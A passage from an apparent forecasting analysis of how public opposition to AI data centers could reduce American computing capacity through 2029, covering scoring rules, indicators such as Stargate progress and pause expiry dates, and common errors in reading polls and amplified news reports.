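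A forecaster can score each answer by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the probability and squaring the result. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and 0.72 if it does. One result can't show whether 15% was reasonable, but a forecaster can use scores from dozens of questions to check whether they regularly overestimate or underestimate the chance of restrictions.

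### Indicators to watch

Construction starts are the earliest broad sign of a lasting effect. Another measure is the record power capacity of a single AI data center, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Opponents often target the largest campuses, so growth in the record could slow before growth in total capacity. But developers might respond by splitting a campus into several smaller ones, which could slow the record without slowing the total.

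OpenAI's Stargate project is one programme whose progress anyone can follow. Epoch AI projects that the project's American sites will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, up from 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026. If the project falls behind, the reason for each delay will matter as much as its length, because public backlash may not be the cause.

The expiry dates of pauses give direct evidence of how long restrictions last. Oregon's permit freeze is due to end in July 2027, and Sarasota County's pause could end that month at the earliest. Two years is too long for the friction scenario if councils and states let most of their pauses lapse, and too short if they keep renewing them or turn them into permanent zoning bans.

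Share prices react sooner but are harder to interpret. According to Sean, an index of American-listed chip companies fell 12.2% on 5 November 2026, two days after the elections, in its worst day since March 2020. Investors may have expected fewer new data centers, but technology shares were falling more widely, and SemiAnalysis soon cut its forecast mainly for other reasons. Interest rates on loans to data center developers would be more informative, especially if lenders began charging more in states where opposition was strong.

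A serious accident should immediately raise the probability of a national restriction from 12% to 40%, and the expected American shortfall from 8.2 to 15.5 gigawatts. A year without an accident should lower the probability a little, because less time would remain before the end of 2029.

### Common errors

*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data centers face new risks after the elections. That is about three times what SemiAnalysis expected the country to add in 2028, so developers would not have built most of it by then even without opposition.

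A careful estimate can also become alarming as others repeat it. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that as many as half of the data center projects due that year could face delays, and that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how Bloomberg published an article in April about shortages of Chinese electrical parts, and several technology news sites then ran more alarming versions of the story. By June, a claim was circulating that half of American capacity for 2026 would be late or cancelled.

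If the three scenarios left out displacement (leakage), the forecast would overestimate the expected world shortfall by about three-quarters, at 12.3 gigawatts instead of 7.

Treating polls as behaviour can overstate the effect of backlash. Seven in ten Americans opposed a data center near their home, but the forecast's gross loss from local friction is 8%. Intense opposition can still lead to restrictions, as in Seattle, where the council voted unanimously in June to freeze large new data centers after more than 98,000 emails from the public, according to Iceotope. The capacity lost depends on what developers had planned to build there, which the number of emails doesn't measure.

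Famous cases alone can't show how often resistance to a technology succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the same limit because it deliberately searches for technologies that people resisted, though that is a sensible way to learn how resistance works. To estimate the success rate, a researcher would list technologies that faced organised opposition in a given decade before looking at what happened to them, and then count how often the opposition succeeded.
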